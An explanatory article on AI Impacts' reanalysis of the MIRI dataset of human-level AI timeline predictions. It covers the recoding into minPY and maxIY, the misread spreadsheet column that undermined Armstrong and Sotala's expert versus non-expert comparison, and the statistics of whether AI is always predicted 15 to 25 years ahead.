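# AI Impacts' Reanalysis of the MIRI AI Predictions Dataset

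## The MIRI dataset and how AI Impacts recoded it

The MIRI AI predictions dataset is a collection of public statements about when human-level AI, a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's, will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned it. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed it in 2012. The research project AI Impacts later removed about a third of the entries and interpreted the rest by a different rule. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* described these changes in May 2015. A year later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that the best-known finding of the 2012 analysis, that experts predict no differently from non-experts, came from a misread spreadsheet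 column.

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI before it arrives, but a collection of past predictions gives some help in deciding how far to trust the people who work on AI. An analyst can check whether specialists agree with one another and whether predictions that are still open resemble those that have already failed.

### The original collection

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched for predictions, and Sotala sorted the results into categories. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, arranged the commission. The search found 257 predictions going back to 1950, under a broad definition of "prediction". *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong 2012) explains that even a philosophical argument that computers cannot think because they have no bodies counted as one. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI, or something Armstrong could construe as one.

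That restriction excludes claims that AI was impossible from the 95, because such claims have no date. Armstrong noted that many people were ready to say AI was impossible in the early decades of computing, so the dated predictions from that period over-represent people who thought AI would come.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded from the 95 predictions that experts widely contradicted one another, and that their predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as past predictions that had failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

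### Armstrong's median dates

To compare the statements at all, Armstrong had to turn each one into a single year, which he called the median date. Very few predictors had said anything as convenient as "a 50% chance by year X". Some gave ranges, and some had a weaker or a stronger machine in mind. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline prediction data*, listed the rules he followed:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
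- For a year with a 50% probability attached, he took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the prediction of the median expert.
- For a date that referred to partial AI or to superintelligent AI, with no other estimate, he took the date as it stood.

He defended the last rule by arguing that the list had about as many predictions of subhuman AI as of superhuman AI, and few of either. The errors should then roughly cancel in an average, though these individual entries may still be wrong.

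Phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" fit none of the rules cleanly, because they could describe a range or name an end date. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and decided case by case, always choosing either a year the predictor had given or the midpoint of a range. If someone said "within thirty years" in 2000, the median date is 2015 if the phrase describes a range from 2000 to 2030, and 2030 if it names an end date. In general, the two readings of "within N years" are N/2 years apart, so the analyst's choice changes the result most for the vaguest and most distant predictions.

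In *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at the institute's Singularity Summit, Armstrong (2012) described the extraction of medians as "somewhat subjective". When an audience member asked whether he had filtered the predictions by what each person meant by AI, he said he had not. He had kept anything in the vicinity of general AI because he had too little data to split further. He also released a second copy of the data without his medians and encouraged other people to produce their own, provided that they fixed their criteria in advance. AI Impacts mentioned that he wanted independent readings when it presented its own coding as an alternative to his.

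### Which entries AI Impacts removed and added

AI Impacts edited the list of predictions before it changed the coding. An edited version was available by September 2014, when *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (Grace, 2014) linked to it for readers of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The first edit AI Impacts lists concerns a few entries that summarised large surveys. Armstrong had given each of these a single median date and included it alongside individual predictions. AI Impacts thought survey medians and individual public predictions different enough to consider separately. People answer a survey because someone asked them, while those who make public statements have mostly chosen to speak.

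AI Impacts next removed duplicates, where the same prediction had entered the list through different sources. It then removed repeat predictions made by the same person less than ten years apart. AI Impacts gives no separate reason for the ten-year rule, but the rule stops people who predict often from being counted several times. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) names Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec as people who each appear at least twice in the original list.

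The ten-year rule hides changes of mind that happen within ten years. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science around 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports both predictions. It was written for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on AI risk. The rule would keep only one of the two predictions, so the sixteen-year shift between them would disappear from the data. That loss is acceptable for studying how opinion is distributed across people, but it makes the edited dataset a poor source on how individuals revise their forecasts.

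AI Impacts also deleted some data that appeared to come from a biased search when it could not correct the bias. If a collector chooses predictions partly for their content, the dates reflect the collector's choices as well as the predictors' opinions. AI Impacts removed other entries because they did not seem to be about general AI. It was stricter about this than Armstrong, who had preferred a larger sample to a cleaner one. It says it may have removed a few more entries for similar reasons. It added predictions it knew of that Wang and Potter had missed, and corrected small typographic errors.

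The number of entries fell from 95 to 65. Since the 65 include additions, AI Impacts must have deleted more than 30 entries, roughly a third of the original list. Many of these decisions involved judgment, and a different editor would have made some of them differently. The last sheet of the edited file lists the deleted entries, most with an explanation, so a reader who disagrees can restore them. AI Impacts kept changing the file as it found errors and omissions, so its published figures may not match every later version exactly.

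### minPY and maxIY

In place of the median date, AI Impacts recorded one or two years for each statement:

- The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not.
- The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year at which the statement implies that human-level AI is still less likely than not.

If someone says that AI will arrive in about 2045, AI Impacts records 2045 for both minPY and maxIY. If someone says "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050", it records a maxIY of 2050 and no minPY, because the person might expect AI in 2060 or never. Few predictors spoke in terms of probability, so AI Impacts, like Armstrong, had to interpret their statements roughly.

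The two years describe what the statement implies. The speaker's full opinion may be quite different. Let T be the year at which a person's own probability that human-level AI has arrived reaches one half. That probability can only stay level or rise as the years go by. If a statement implies that AI is more likely than not by some year, T cannot be later than that year; if it implies that AI is still unlikely at some year, T cannot be earlier. Assuming that the coder has understood the statement correctly, this gives

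maxIY ≤ T ≤ minPY

whenever both years exist. A minPY is therefore an upper bound on the date at which the speaker thinks AI becomes probable, and a maxIY is a lower bound.

Two similar remarks show how AI Impacts' coding differs from the median date. Suppose that in 2000 one person says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years". The first remark has a median date of 2100, while the second has a median date of 2050 if Armstrong reads it as a range from 2000 to 2100. The speakers probably did not mean to disagree by half a century. AI Impacts' coding gives both remarks a minPY of 2100. Only the first has a maxIY, also 2100, because "within" does not imply that AI is unlikely at any particular time before the deadline.

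AI Impacts points out that its new coding can record a date much later than the one a person expects. In another of its invented examples, a person who says "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD" receives a minPY of 3000, even though "obviously" makes it clear that the person expects AI much sooner. Armstrong's rules would not fix this, since the midpoint of a range from 2000 to 3000 is 2500. The wording of a question can cause the same problem. If somebody thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020, but an interviewer asks only whether it will exist in 2060, the answer "yes" produces a minPY of 2060.

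The minPY figures thus tend to be late, and a graph of them shows the latest dates consistent with what people said. How late they are depends on the share of entries that are loose deadlines of this kind rather than plain estimates such as "about 2045".

### The summary figures

AI Impacts compared four sets of dates: Armstrong's median dates for the original 95 entries, his median dates after the edits, and its own two measures for the edited list.

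| | Original median dates | Updated median dates | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |

The bottom row shows that removing a third of the entries left the median of Armstrong's dates at 2030. Changing the coding had more effect, but still a small one, moving the median three years later for maxIY and seven years later for minPY. A later minPY is expected because it takes the end of a "within" phrase, where a median date may take the middle. The four years between 2033 and 2037 are not a margin of error, because some statements have only one of the two dates and the two medians therefore describe partly different sets of predictions.

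The means are much less informative because a few extreme dates dominate them. A predicted date cannot be earlier than the prediction itself but can fall any distance after it, so the distribution has a long tail on one side only. Armstrong and Sotala reported that seven of the original predictions fell after 2100. One very late date was Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by when he released the data. Removing it from the original 95 predictions would lower the mean by nearly two years. In a list of 65, a single minPY of 3000 would raise the mean by almost fifteen years if the other dates averaged 2040. In both cases, the median would move by half a place in the ranking and might not change by even a year.

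This also explains how the top row can change while the bottom row stays the same. With 65 entries instead of 95, each remaining outlier has about one and a half times its former weight, which could raise the mean from 2040 to 2046 without any shift in typical opinion. The fact that minPY and maxIY have the same mean isn't meaningful either. AI Impacts itself calls these means fairly meaningless.

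### How independent the predictions are

Cleaning the list does not turn it into a fair sample of opinion. Muehlhauser looked at who had made the predictions and found that about 70% of them came from three clusters of people. Five were forecasts that the earliest AI scientists made before 1971. Another 18 came from a tight-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where people discussed transhumanism and the technological singularity. The remaining 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make 46 of 65 forecasts, or 71%. (Muehlhauser gives the number of other forecasts as 29, which must be a slip, since 65 less 46 is 19.)

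His collection appears to be the edited dataset. He worked from a graph by Grace. Muehlhauser explains in a companion study of AI timelines that Grace made the graph from all known individual predictions and surveys. Both collections contain 65 individual forecasts, and he describes his spreadsheet as the AI Impacts predictions dataset with his own categories added. The overlap should be complete, apart from any small changes AI Impacts made between versions, and the 70% applies directly to the figures in the table above.

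The clusters matter because most ways of judging a pattern in 65 predictions assume that the predictions are independent. People who read the same mailing list for years share arguments, so one mistaken argument can affect many predictions. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but if dates within a cluster had a correlation of 0.1 and no other dates were correlated, the mean of the 65 dates would be about as reliable as the mean of 28 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 within clusters, it would be about as reliable as the mean of 18.

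The link between predictions probably differs from cluster to cluster. Kruel's interviewees were a mixed group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, and there is no particular reason to think they had persuaded each other of a date. But Kruel asked them all more or less the same questions within a short period, and Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the series as a survey. AI Impacts likewise places the interviews somewhere between statements and surveys. This is hard to square with its first edit, which removed summaries of surveys from the list but left individual answers to something much like a survey, and these make up more than a third of the remaining entries.

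When the 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* came out, a commenter in a LessWrong discussion suggested that the dates might cluster because experts were approaching a consensus and non-experts were following it. Armstrong replied that predictors very rarely quoted one another and that many of the predictions seemed to be individual guesses. The commenter answered that forecasters of the 2012 American election had all been reading each other's blogs, but someone who saw only their prediction pages would have thought they were independent. Missing citations are weak evidence of independence, and Muehlhauser's later count supports the commenter, at least for the futurists.

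Wang and Potter, whom MIRI paid, found many predictions from sources close to the institute. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser thought that people with connections in machine learning might have found a fairly different set, and in his own reading he came across several qualifying forecasts that the collection lacked.

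Muehlhauser also warned that much of the dataset came from secondary sources, which often disagreed with the originals when he compared them. The original list includes Brad Darrach, a journalist who wrote about AI for *Life* magazine in 1970. Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this. A dataset that relies on such articles may contain dates that no researcher predicted. For these reasons, Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collected forecasts.

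### Why AI Impacts did not rerun the 2012 tests

AI Impacts chose not to repeat Armstrong and Sotala's comparisons on the cleaner list, because it regarded most of the 2012 findings as qualitative. Whether a graph shows a "visible difference" between experts and non-experts depends on the viewer's judgment, and AI Impacts thought it might judge the same data differently from Armstrong and Sotala. If it reached a different verdict on the edited data, nobody could tell whether the editing or the change of judge was responsible.

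The argument is sound for the graphs but less convincing for the paper's counts, such as the share of predictions that fall within a given span of years, because anyone could redo those from the edited list. AI Impacts preferred to approach some of the same questions by other methods, such as re-sorting the predictors into four groups by field of work. So the 2012 conclusions about experts still rest on the original 95 entries, including duplicates and survey summaries, and on the labels in the original spreadsheet.

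## The misread column behind the expert comparison

Armstrong and Sotala wrote that they had marked each of the 95 predictions as "expert" or "non-expert". By experts they meant people with a background in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development. The non-experts were journalists, writers and amateurs. They expected the experts to do better, and their argument that this had not happened has four steps:

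1. Experts made 62 of the predictions and non-experts made 33.
2. The two groups' graphs of time to AI, the number of years between the making of a prediction and the date it gives, are almost identical. For example, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.
3. If experts and non-experts produce the same pattern of dates, they may well be using similar psychological procedures to reach them.
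4. There is therefore no indication that expertise adds anything to an estimate of when AI will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that experts could still be more accurate despite the similar graphs. They were less cautious in their introduction, where they wrote that "no category of predictors stands out from the crowd". The argument fails because the groups of 62 and 33 do not separate experts from non-experts.

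### What the column recorded

In May 2016, Grace pointed out that the public spreadsheet does not record whether a predictor is an expert. It has eight columns for how the person reached the prediction: outside view (an argument from similar past cases), causal model, noncausal model, philosophical argument, expert authority, non-expert authority, restatement and unclear. She concluded that someone had read the "expert authority" column as a list of experts.

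Part of her evidence was that no other column could plausibly have been used. The counts also match exactly, with 62 predictions labeled "expert authority" and 33 not. Sotala, who had coded the data, told her that this must be what had happened, and she reports that both authors agreed the finding was based on an error.

From the comments in the file, Grace inferred that "expert authority" covers experts who offered nothing beyond their own intuition, and also non-experts who took their view from experts. The comparison therefore divided people like this:

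| | Actual experts | Actual non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as experts (62) | Those who gave no reasons | Those who relied on expert opinion |
| Counted as non-experts (33) | Those who used a model or an argument | Most of the rest |

An AI researcher who carefully extrapolated trends in computing power counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's guess counted as an expert. The 33 also included some restatements and unclear cases.

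The column sometimes classifies predictors correctly, which may be why the mistake lasted four years. Armstrong mentioned in 2012 that he had counted his own 2007 prediction as non-expert, and the 2012 paper lists it among those based simply on the predictor's feelings. A non-expert's bare guess would naturally go under "non-expert authority", so the method label does separate experts from non-experts when they are only guessing, but not when they gave reasons or relied on someone else's judgment.

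When a commenter asked how Grace had noticed the problem, she could not remember exactly. She guessed that she had wanted to see how the expert comparison would look without the entries AI Impacts had deleted, and had searched for the relevant part of the spreadsheet without finding it. AI Impacts had known of a problem for some time. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, updated in June 2015, already described the finding as in doubt because of errors in the analysis. Grace delayed her post because she hoped to classify the predictors properly first, then published without doing so to stop people relying on the result.

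Sotala replied publicly that a communication error had led to a misunderstanding of how he had coded the data. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that he and Armstrong had released the data, which allowed Grace to find the mistake. He was right to value the release, because the expert label described in the paper sounds reasonable, and a reader without the spreadsheet would have had no reason to doubt it.

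### How badly the labels fit

Brooks, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Good and Moravec each appear on both sides of the comparison, because each has at least one prediction with the "expert authority" label and at least one without it. As Grace observed, agreement between experts and non-experts is less surprising when some of them are the same people. But these repeated names account for only a little over 10% of the data, so they cannot be the main reason the graphs look alike.

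She also listed five other people who seemed to be misclassified, if an expert is someone who works or has worked in AI. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both research artificial general intelligence, and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, lack the "expert authority" label. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach have it, Darrach presumably because his article reported the views of AI researchers.

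Grace had not checked everyone's expertise carefully. She had the impression that "expert authority" and real expertise were fairly closely related, since only about 10 of the 95 entries were obviously dubious, though about 30 more were dubious for other reasons. She still thought the match was too poor for the result to be much evidence about experts.

A rough calculation shows what an error of this size would do. Suppose that the five repeated predictors all count as experts and that each has one entry on the wrong side. Together with Goertzel, Hutter and Warwick, this puts eight experts among the 33 supposed non-experts. Bostrom and Darrach are two non-experts among the 62 supposed experts. If the misplaced people predict like the rest of their true group, the comparison shows

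1 − 8/33 − 2/62 ≈ 0.73

of any real difference. A true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as a gap of about 15. Ten misplaced entries would thus blur a large difference between experts and non-experts without hiding it. But ten is only the number of obvious cases, and a proper check might find many more.

Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison did unintentionally show that predictions resting on expert authority look much like all the others. Grace doubted that this meant much, because whether people give reasons on a given occasion seems fairly random. Kurzweil's date, for example, does not change much depending on whether he happens to mention hardware trends.

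### How much a correct comparison could have shown

Correct labels would still have left a weak test, because the groups are small. Armstrong and Sotala judged the similarity of the graphs by eye, but their counts for the 16-to-25-year range are enough for a standard test of the difference between two proportions. Of all 95 predictions, 34 (about 36%) fall in that range. If experts and non-experts were equally likely to choose it, the standard error of the gap between their shares would be

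√(0.358 × 0.642 × (1/62 + 1/33)) ≈ 0.103,

or about 10 percentage points. To be significant at the 5% level, a gap must be about twice that, or 20 points. The observed gap was 5.5 points.

This is weak evidence of similarity, because much larger gaps would also not have been significant. With 21 of 62 experts in the range, the test would have found no significant difference if anywhere from 5 to 18 of the 33 non-experts had also chosen it. Those limits correspond to less than half the experts' rate and more than one and a half times it.

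If the true gap were 20 points, a sample of this size would detect it only about half the time. The gap would have to be about 29 points for an 80% chance of detection. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume 95 independent predictions and the original list contains duplicates. The test also covers only one part of the graph, the 16-to-25-year range. Two groups could choose that range equally often even if one put most of its other predictions within a decade and the other put them a century away.

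### Four groups instead of two

AI Impacts separated the predictors by field instead. It sorted them as best it could, going by their apparent research areas and activities, into AGI researchers (people working specifically on artificial general intelligence), other AI researchers, futurists and others. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts gives these group sizes and median minimum probable years (minPY):

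| Group | Predictions | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AI Impacts gives the futurists' median as 2030 on its dataset page and as 2031 in *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The median for the others varies more. Elsewhere on the dataset page, in a comparison with surveys, AI Impacts puts it at 2062 and doesn't explain the difference from 2101. With only six predictions in a group, adding or reclassifying one or two can move the median by decades.

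AGI researchers were more optimistic than other AI researchers throughout the range of opinion. AI Impacts found a gap of about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least 60 years between the least optimistic. Other AI researchers were at least a decade more optimistic than the "others" at every percentile. Grace thought the groups looked fairly different. Armstrong, who recounted the predictions by group in response to her post, agreed that AGI researchers were optimistic and the "others" pessimistic.

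If these differences are real, they explain how a comparison of experts with non-experts could show little difference even with correct labels. The obvious grouping counts both sorts of AI researcher as experts, and futurists and others as non-experts. The non-experts would then include both the group with the earliest median and the group with the latest, so their combined median could lie anywhere between about 2030 and 2101, while the experts' would lie between 2033 and 2051. The two medians might easily coincide, even though neither group of non-experts predicts the same dates as the experts.

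The boundary between experts and non-experts is also uncertain. Armstrong and Sotala's description of an expert includes people in software development, so some futurists would qualify. Counting them as experts would make the experts' predicted dates earlier and leave the non-experts with mostly late ones. An analyst could therefore create or remove a difference between the groups by reclassifying the futurists.

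But the evidence for differences between the four groups is also weak. If individual dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 years, chance alone would produce a gap of 18 years or more between the medians of groups of 13 and 16 about one time in eight. In addition, the predictions were made over a span of at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether AGI researchers made theirs earlier than other AI researchers.

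The timing of predictions can matter a great deal. Among predictions made before 2000, the median minPY was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists, the reverse of the order in later predictions. AI Impacts attributes this at least partly to the AI researchers having made their predictions much earlier, since people tend to predict AI about the same number of years ahead, whenever they make the prediction.

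### Different dates, more knowledge and greater accuracy

The 2012 argument conflates three claims about experts: that they predict different dates from other people, that they know more about when AI will arrive, and that their predictions are more accurate. The graphs are direct evidence only for or against the first claim.

AI Impacts thought similar predictions from experts and lay people would be only weak evidence against expertise, even if the finding had been sound, because lay people may get their information from experts. Experts could then know more and still predict the same dates as everyone else. The spreadsheet contains examples of lay people doing this, if Grace is right that some entries have the "expert authority" label because a non-expert relied on experts.

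A difference between experts' and outsiders' predicted dates does not show that the experts know more. AI Impacts gives the example of forecasters who all make honest but noisy guesses about a field's prospects. If only the most optimistic enter the field, its members will predict earlier dates than outsiders without having better information. AGI researchers' early dates could arise this way, since someone who thought AGI was a century away would have less reason to work on it. AI Impacts concluded only that a difference between groups points to either extra information on one side or a bias.

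Graphs of time to AI can also hide very large differences in accuracy. One group might have predicted AI in 60 years when asked in 1965 and in 20 years when asked in 2005, while another gave the same answers in the opposite order. Their graphs would be identical, because each group made one prediction of 20 years and one of 60. But the first group predicted AI in 2025 both times, while the second predicted it in 1985 and then in 2065. If AI arrived in 2025, the first group would have been exactly right and the second wrong by 40 years each time.

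In an addition to his reply, Sotala defended the paper's broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He argued that the error did not affect three other lines of evidence: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have proved false, and psychological research suggests that expertise in this area should be very hard to develop.

The finding that experts disagree depends on the error more than he suggested. Armstrong and Sotala described predictions fifty years apart as common among experts, but they identified those experts by the same misread column. The finding probably still holds, because AI Impacts' groups of researchers also disagree by decades. Such disagreement means that many individual predictions must be badly wrong, but AI Impacts remarked that the predictions taken together may still be informative. The failed predictions are known to be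 wrong whoever made them, but they do not show whether experts fail less often than other people.

The psychological argument does not depend on the spreadsheet. It draws on research showing that experts tend to do well at tasks that are repetitive, can be broken into parts and give quick feedback. Predicting when AI will arrive is a unique task, and most forecasters will not learn whether they were right soon enough to improve. This is a good reason to expect little skill from experts, but AI Impacts had not investigated how strongly these features affect accuracy.

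### Corrections and later use

Grace called the corrected comparison straightforward but did not have time to do it, and no one appears to have published one since. Someone would have to decide for each of the 95 predictions whether the predictor was an expert, ideally without seeing the date. The survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) avoided this labelling problem by recruiting experts and non-experts separately and asking them the same question.

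The public record of the 2012 paper has been only partly corrected. In *Academic Papers*, a list on his website, Sotala warns that one of the paper's conclusions is flawed, links to Grace's post, and says the overall conclusion is "mostly unaffected". The list has no such warning beside his 2014 journal article with Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which also used the dataset. The copy of the 2012 paper on Open Philanthropy's website has no correction. Springer reprinted the paper in 2015, a year before Grace's post, and the reprint's abstract still describes expert and non-expert predictions as indistinguishable. There seems to be no published erratum.

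Researchers still cite the reprint, though not necessarily for the expert comparison. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite it when discussing the limitations of expert surveys. They use it only for the finding that predictions tend to put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which they caution comes from a limited dataset.

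## Whether AI is always predicted 15 to 25 years ahead

The other well-known finding of the 2012 paper, that predictions most often put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, resembles a common saying that AI is always twenty years away. The saying combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Predictions cluster at one distance, about twenty years from the time when people make them.
- That distance stays the same as the decades pass. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote that since the 1940s the expected arrival date had been "receding at a rate of one year per year".
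- Recent predictions therefore share the faults of earlier ones that failed.

Predictions could cluster at twenty years ahead today even if they had clustered at ten years ahead in the 1960s. The predicted time until AI could also stay constant for decades without the forecasts being faulty.

### How strongly predictions cluster

In the original list, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The misread column does not affect this total, because it only determined which side of the expert comparison a prediction went on. Duplicates do affect it, since a 20-year prediction listed twice counts twice towards the cluster. Duplicates outside the 16 to 25 year range can also make the cluster look weaker. For example, Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noticed that an early survey with a median of fifty years seems to appear twice in the original list under different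 names.

Armstrong chose the range after seeing the data. In *AI timeline predictions* he started from the stereotype that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away. His graph did not quite fit this, so he suggested 15 to 25 years instead, and the 2012 paper then presented that range as a folk theory to test. A range picked from the graph will usually contain more predictions than one fixed beforehand. Armstrong's use of midpoints may have added a few more predictions to the range, because it can turn "within forty years" into 20 years and "within fifty years" into 25.

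Predictions still peaked steeply at 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong excluded twelve predictions of AI more than 75 years ahead and found that 40% of the rest fell between 15 and 25 years, and 50% between 15 and 30. On average, each year from 15 to 25 therefore had about twice as many predictions as each year from 25 to 30.

When Armstrong recounted the predictions in 2016 in response to Grace, he used AI Impacts' four groups and a wider range of 10 to 25 years:

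| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Inferred count, 10 to 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 of 58 |

Armstrong gave only percentages. The counts are inferred, because they reproduce his percentages and the group sizes are close to those in the edited list. He seems to have used that list and its minPY dates. If so, his recount avoids both the duplicates and the midpoints.

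He called the data "incredibly sparse" but thought that every group except the "others" still clearly tended to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. The overall share is again 36%, but the range is now about fifteen years wide instead of ten, so the clustering is about a third weaker. The inferred counts give 1.4 predictions per year of distance within the range, and 0.4 per year at other distances up to 75 years. We should expect some peak like this for any difficult invention, since few people expect it within ten years and predictions thin out at long distances. AI Impacts found weak evidence of a tendency to predict AI in about twenty years, and little evidence that bias caused it.

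The saying fits AGI researchers and futurists better than it fits other AI researchers, who put AI more than 75 years away almost as often as 10 to 25 years away. The difference between the two groups of AI researchers may be due to chance. If both groups were equally likely to predict AI in 10 to 25 years, AGI researchers would still choose that range more often by at least this margin about one time in nine.

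### Whether the distance stays constant

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the number of years it gave until AI. Later predictions put AI slightly further ahead, if there is any trend. With about 60 independent predictions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.13 to 0.37. AI Impacts thought the figure was weak evidence about the long run, because most of the predictions came from the last decade or two.

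A correlation near zero is also less informative than it seems. Suppose that forecasters had all aimed at roughly the same calendar year, so that the typical distance shrank by one year every year. If their dates had a standard deviation of 60 years, because of a few very late ones, and the years in which they made the predictions had a standard deviation of 12, the correlation would be

−12/√(12² + 60²) ≈ −0.20.

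This is only a little below the confidence interval, although the distance is anything but constant.

One reader of *AI timeline predictions* redrew Armstrong's graph with lines marking the calendar year of each predicted arrival. He thought that the early predictions were for about 2000 and most later ones for 2015 to 2063, and that 2006 had never been a popular date. That would mean the graph shows a few schools of thought with their own target dates, but the data are too sparse to confirm it.

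AI Impacts also compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones. The shares of the two groups expecting AI within any given number of years differ by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that AI Impacts calculated could easily arise by chance. But the group sizes it gives add up to only 18 early predictions and 41 late ones. With samples this small, the gap would have to be about 38 points to be significant at the 5% level on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the usual test for comparing two distributions. The comparison could therefore have missed a large change in opinion.

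The oldest predictions do look different. The edited list has six from before 1980, and all of them put AI less than 30 years ahead, 30 years being the median for the whole list. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of this would be

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%.

Other accounts of the period also describe great optimism. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites Hans Moravec's claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

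However, the 1.6% figure probably overstates the evidence. It assumes six independent opinions, but the early AI scientists were a small community. AI Impacts says that it chose 2000 as a dividing line without conscious attention to the data, but it does not say the same about 1980. If it chose 1980 after noticing a run of short predictions before then, the calculation does not apply.

A survey from the same period gives stronger evidence about what early researchers thought. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence took part in a 1972 poll, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists 63 answers to the question about human-level AI:

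| Time to AI | Answers |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The median answer is 50 years. The poll seems to have had no option between 20 and 50, so someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. The true median could have been well below 50. Even so, these researchers were not much more optimistic than people in later surveys, whose medians were commonly 20 to 40 years when AI Impacts made the comparison.

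Only 17 of the 63 (27%) chose 20 years or less. If the six public predictors had been a random sample of the same population, the chance of all six being that optimistic would have been about 1 in 2,600. The six are therefore a poor guide to what most researchers believed in 1972. People with exciting expectations may have been more likely to publish them. Opinion may also have changed by 1972, because Muehlhauser counted five forecasts by early AI scientists from before 1971. Grace accepted that researchers might have been extremely optimistic at the beginning, but thought they soon reached something like contemporary views.

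Sotala compared Michie's survey with the rest of the dataset after sorting both into the same broad categories, and the survey answers were still clearly later. He took this as some support for the idea that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than experts who volunteer predictions. Armstrong had reduced the survey to its median in the original dataset, which hid this range of opinion. He remarked that nobody before the 1990s had predicted AI more than fifty years ahead, but 26 people in the survey had.

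### The comparison with failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala identified 15 failed predictions, most of them from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when funding and interest fell. They saw an "uncanny similarity" between the graph of these failures and their other graphs, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases and errors.

AI Impacts objected that this inference ignores a selection bias. A prediction of AI in ten years can fail after ten years, while a prediction of AI in thirty years cannot fail for another two decades. Failed predictions thus include too many short ones. AI Impacts illustrated the problem with an imaginary dataset in which people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 divide their predictions equally between 10, 20 and 30 years. With one prediction of each kind in each year, and counting a date of 2010 as already passed, the position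 in 2010 is:

| | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 1980 predictions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failures among the 1990 predictions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Failures among the 2000 predictions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All failures | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All predictions made from 1980 to 2000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New predictions in 2010 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Whole set, including 2010 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Predictors' habits did not change between 1980 and 2000. They made equal numbers of predictions 10, 20 and 30 years ahead, but the failed predictions at those distances are in the ratio 3:2:1. The full set of predictions can match the failures only if the people predicting in 2010 choose much shorter distances. The smallest 2010 group that produces a match makes six predictions of 10 years, three of 20 and none of 30, with an average of about 13 years, compared with 20 before. A match between the failures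 and all predictions is then evidence that old and new predictions differ, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

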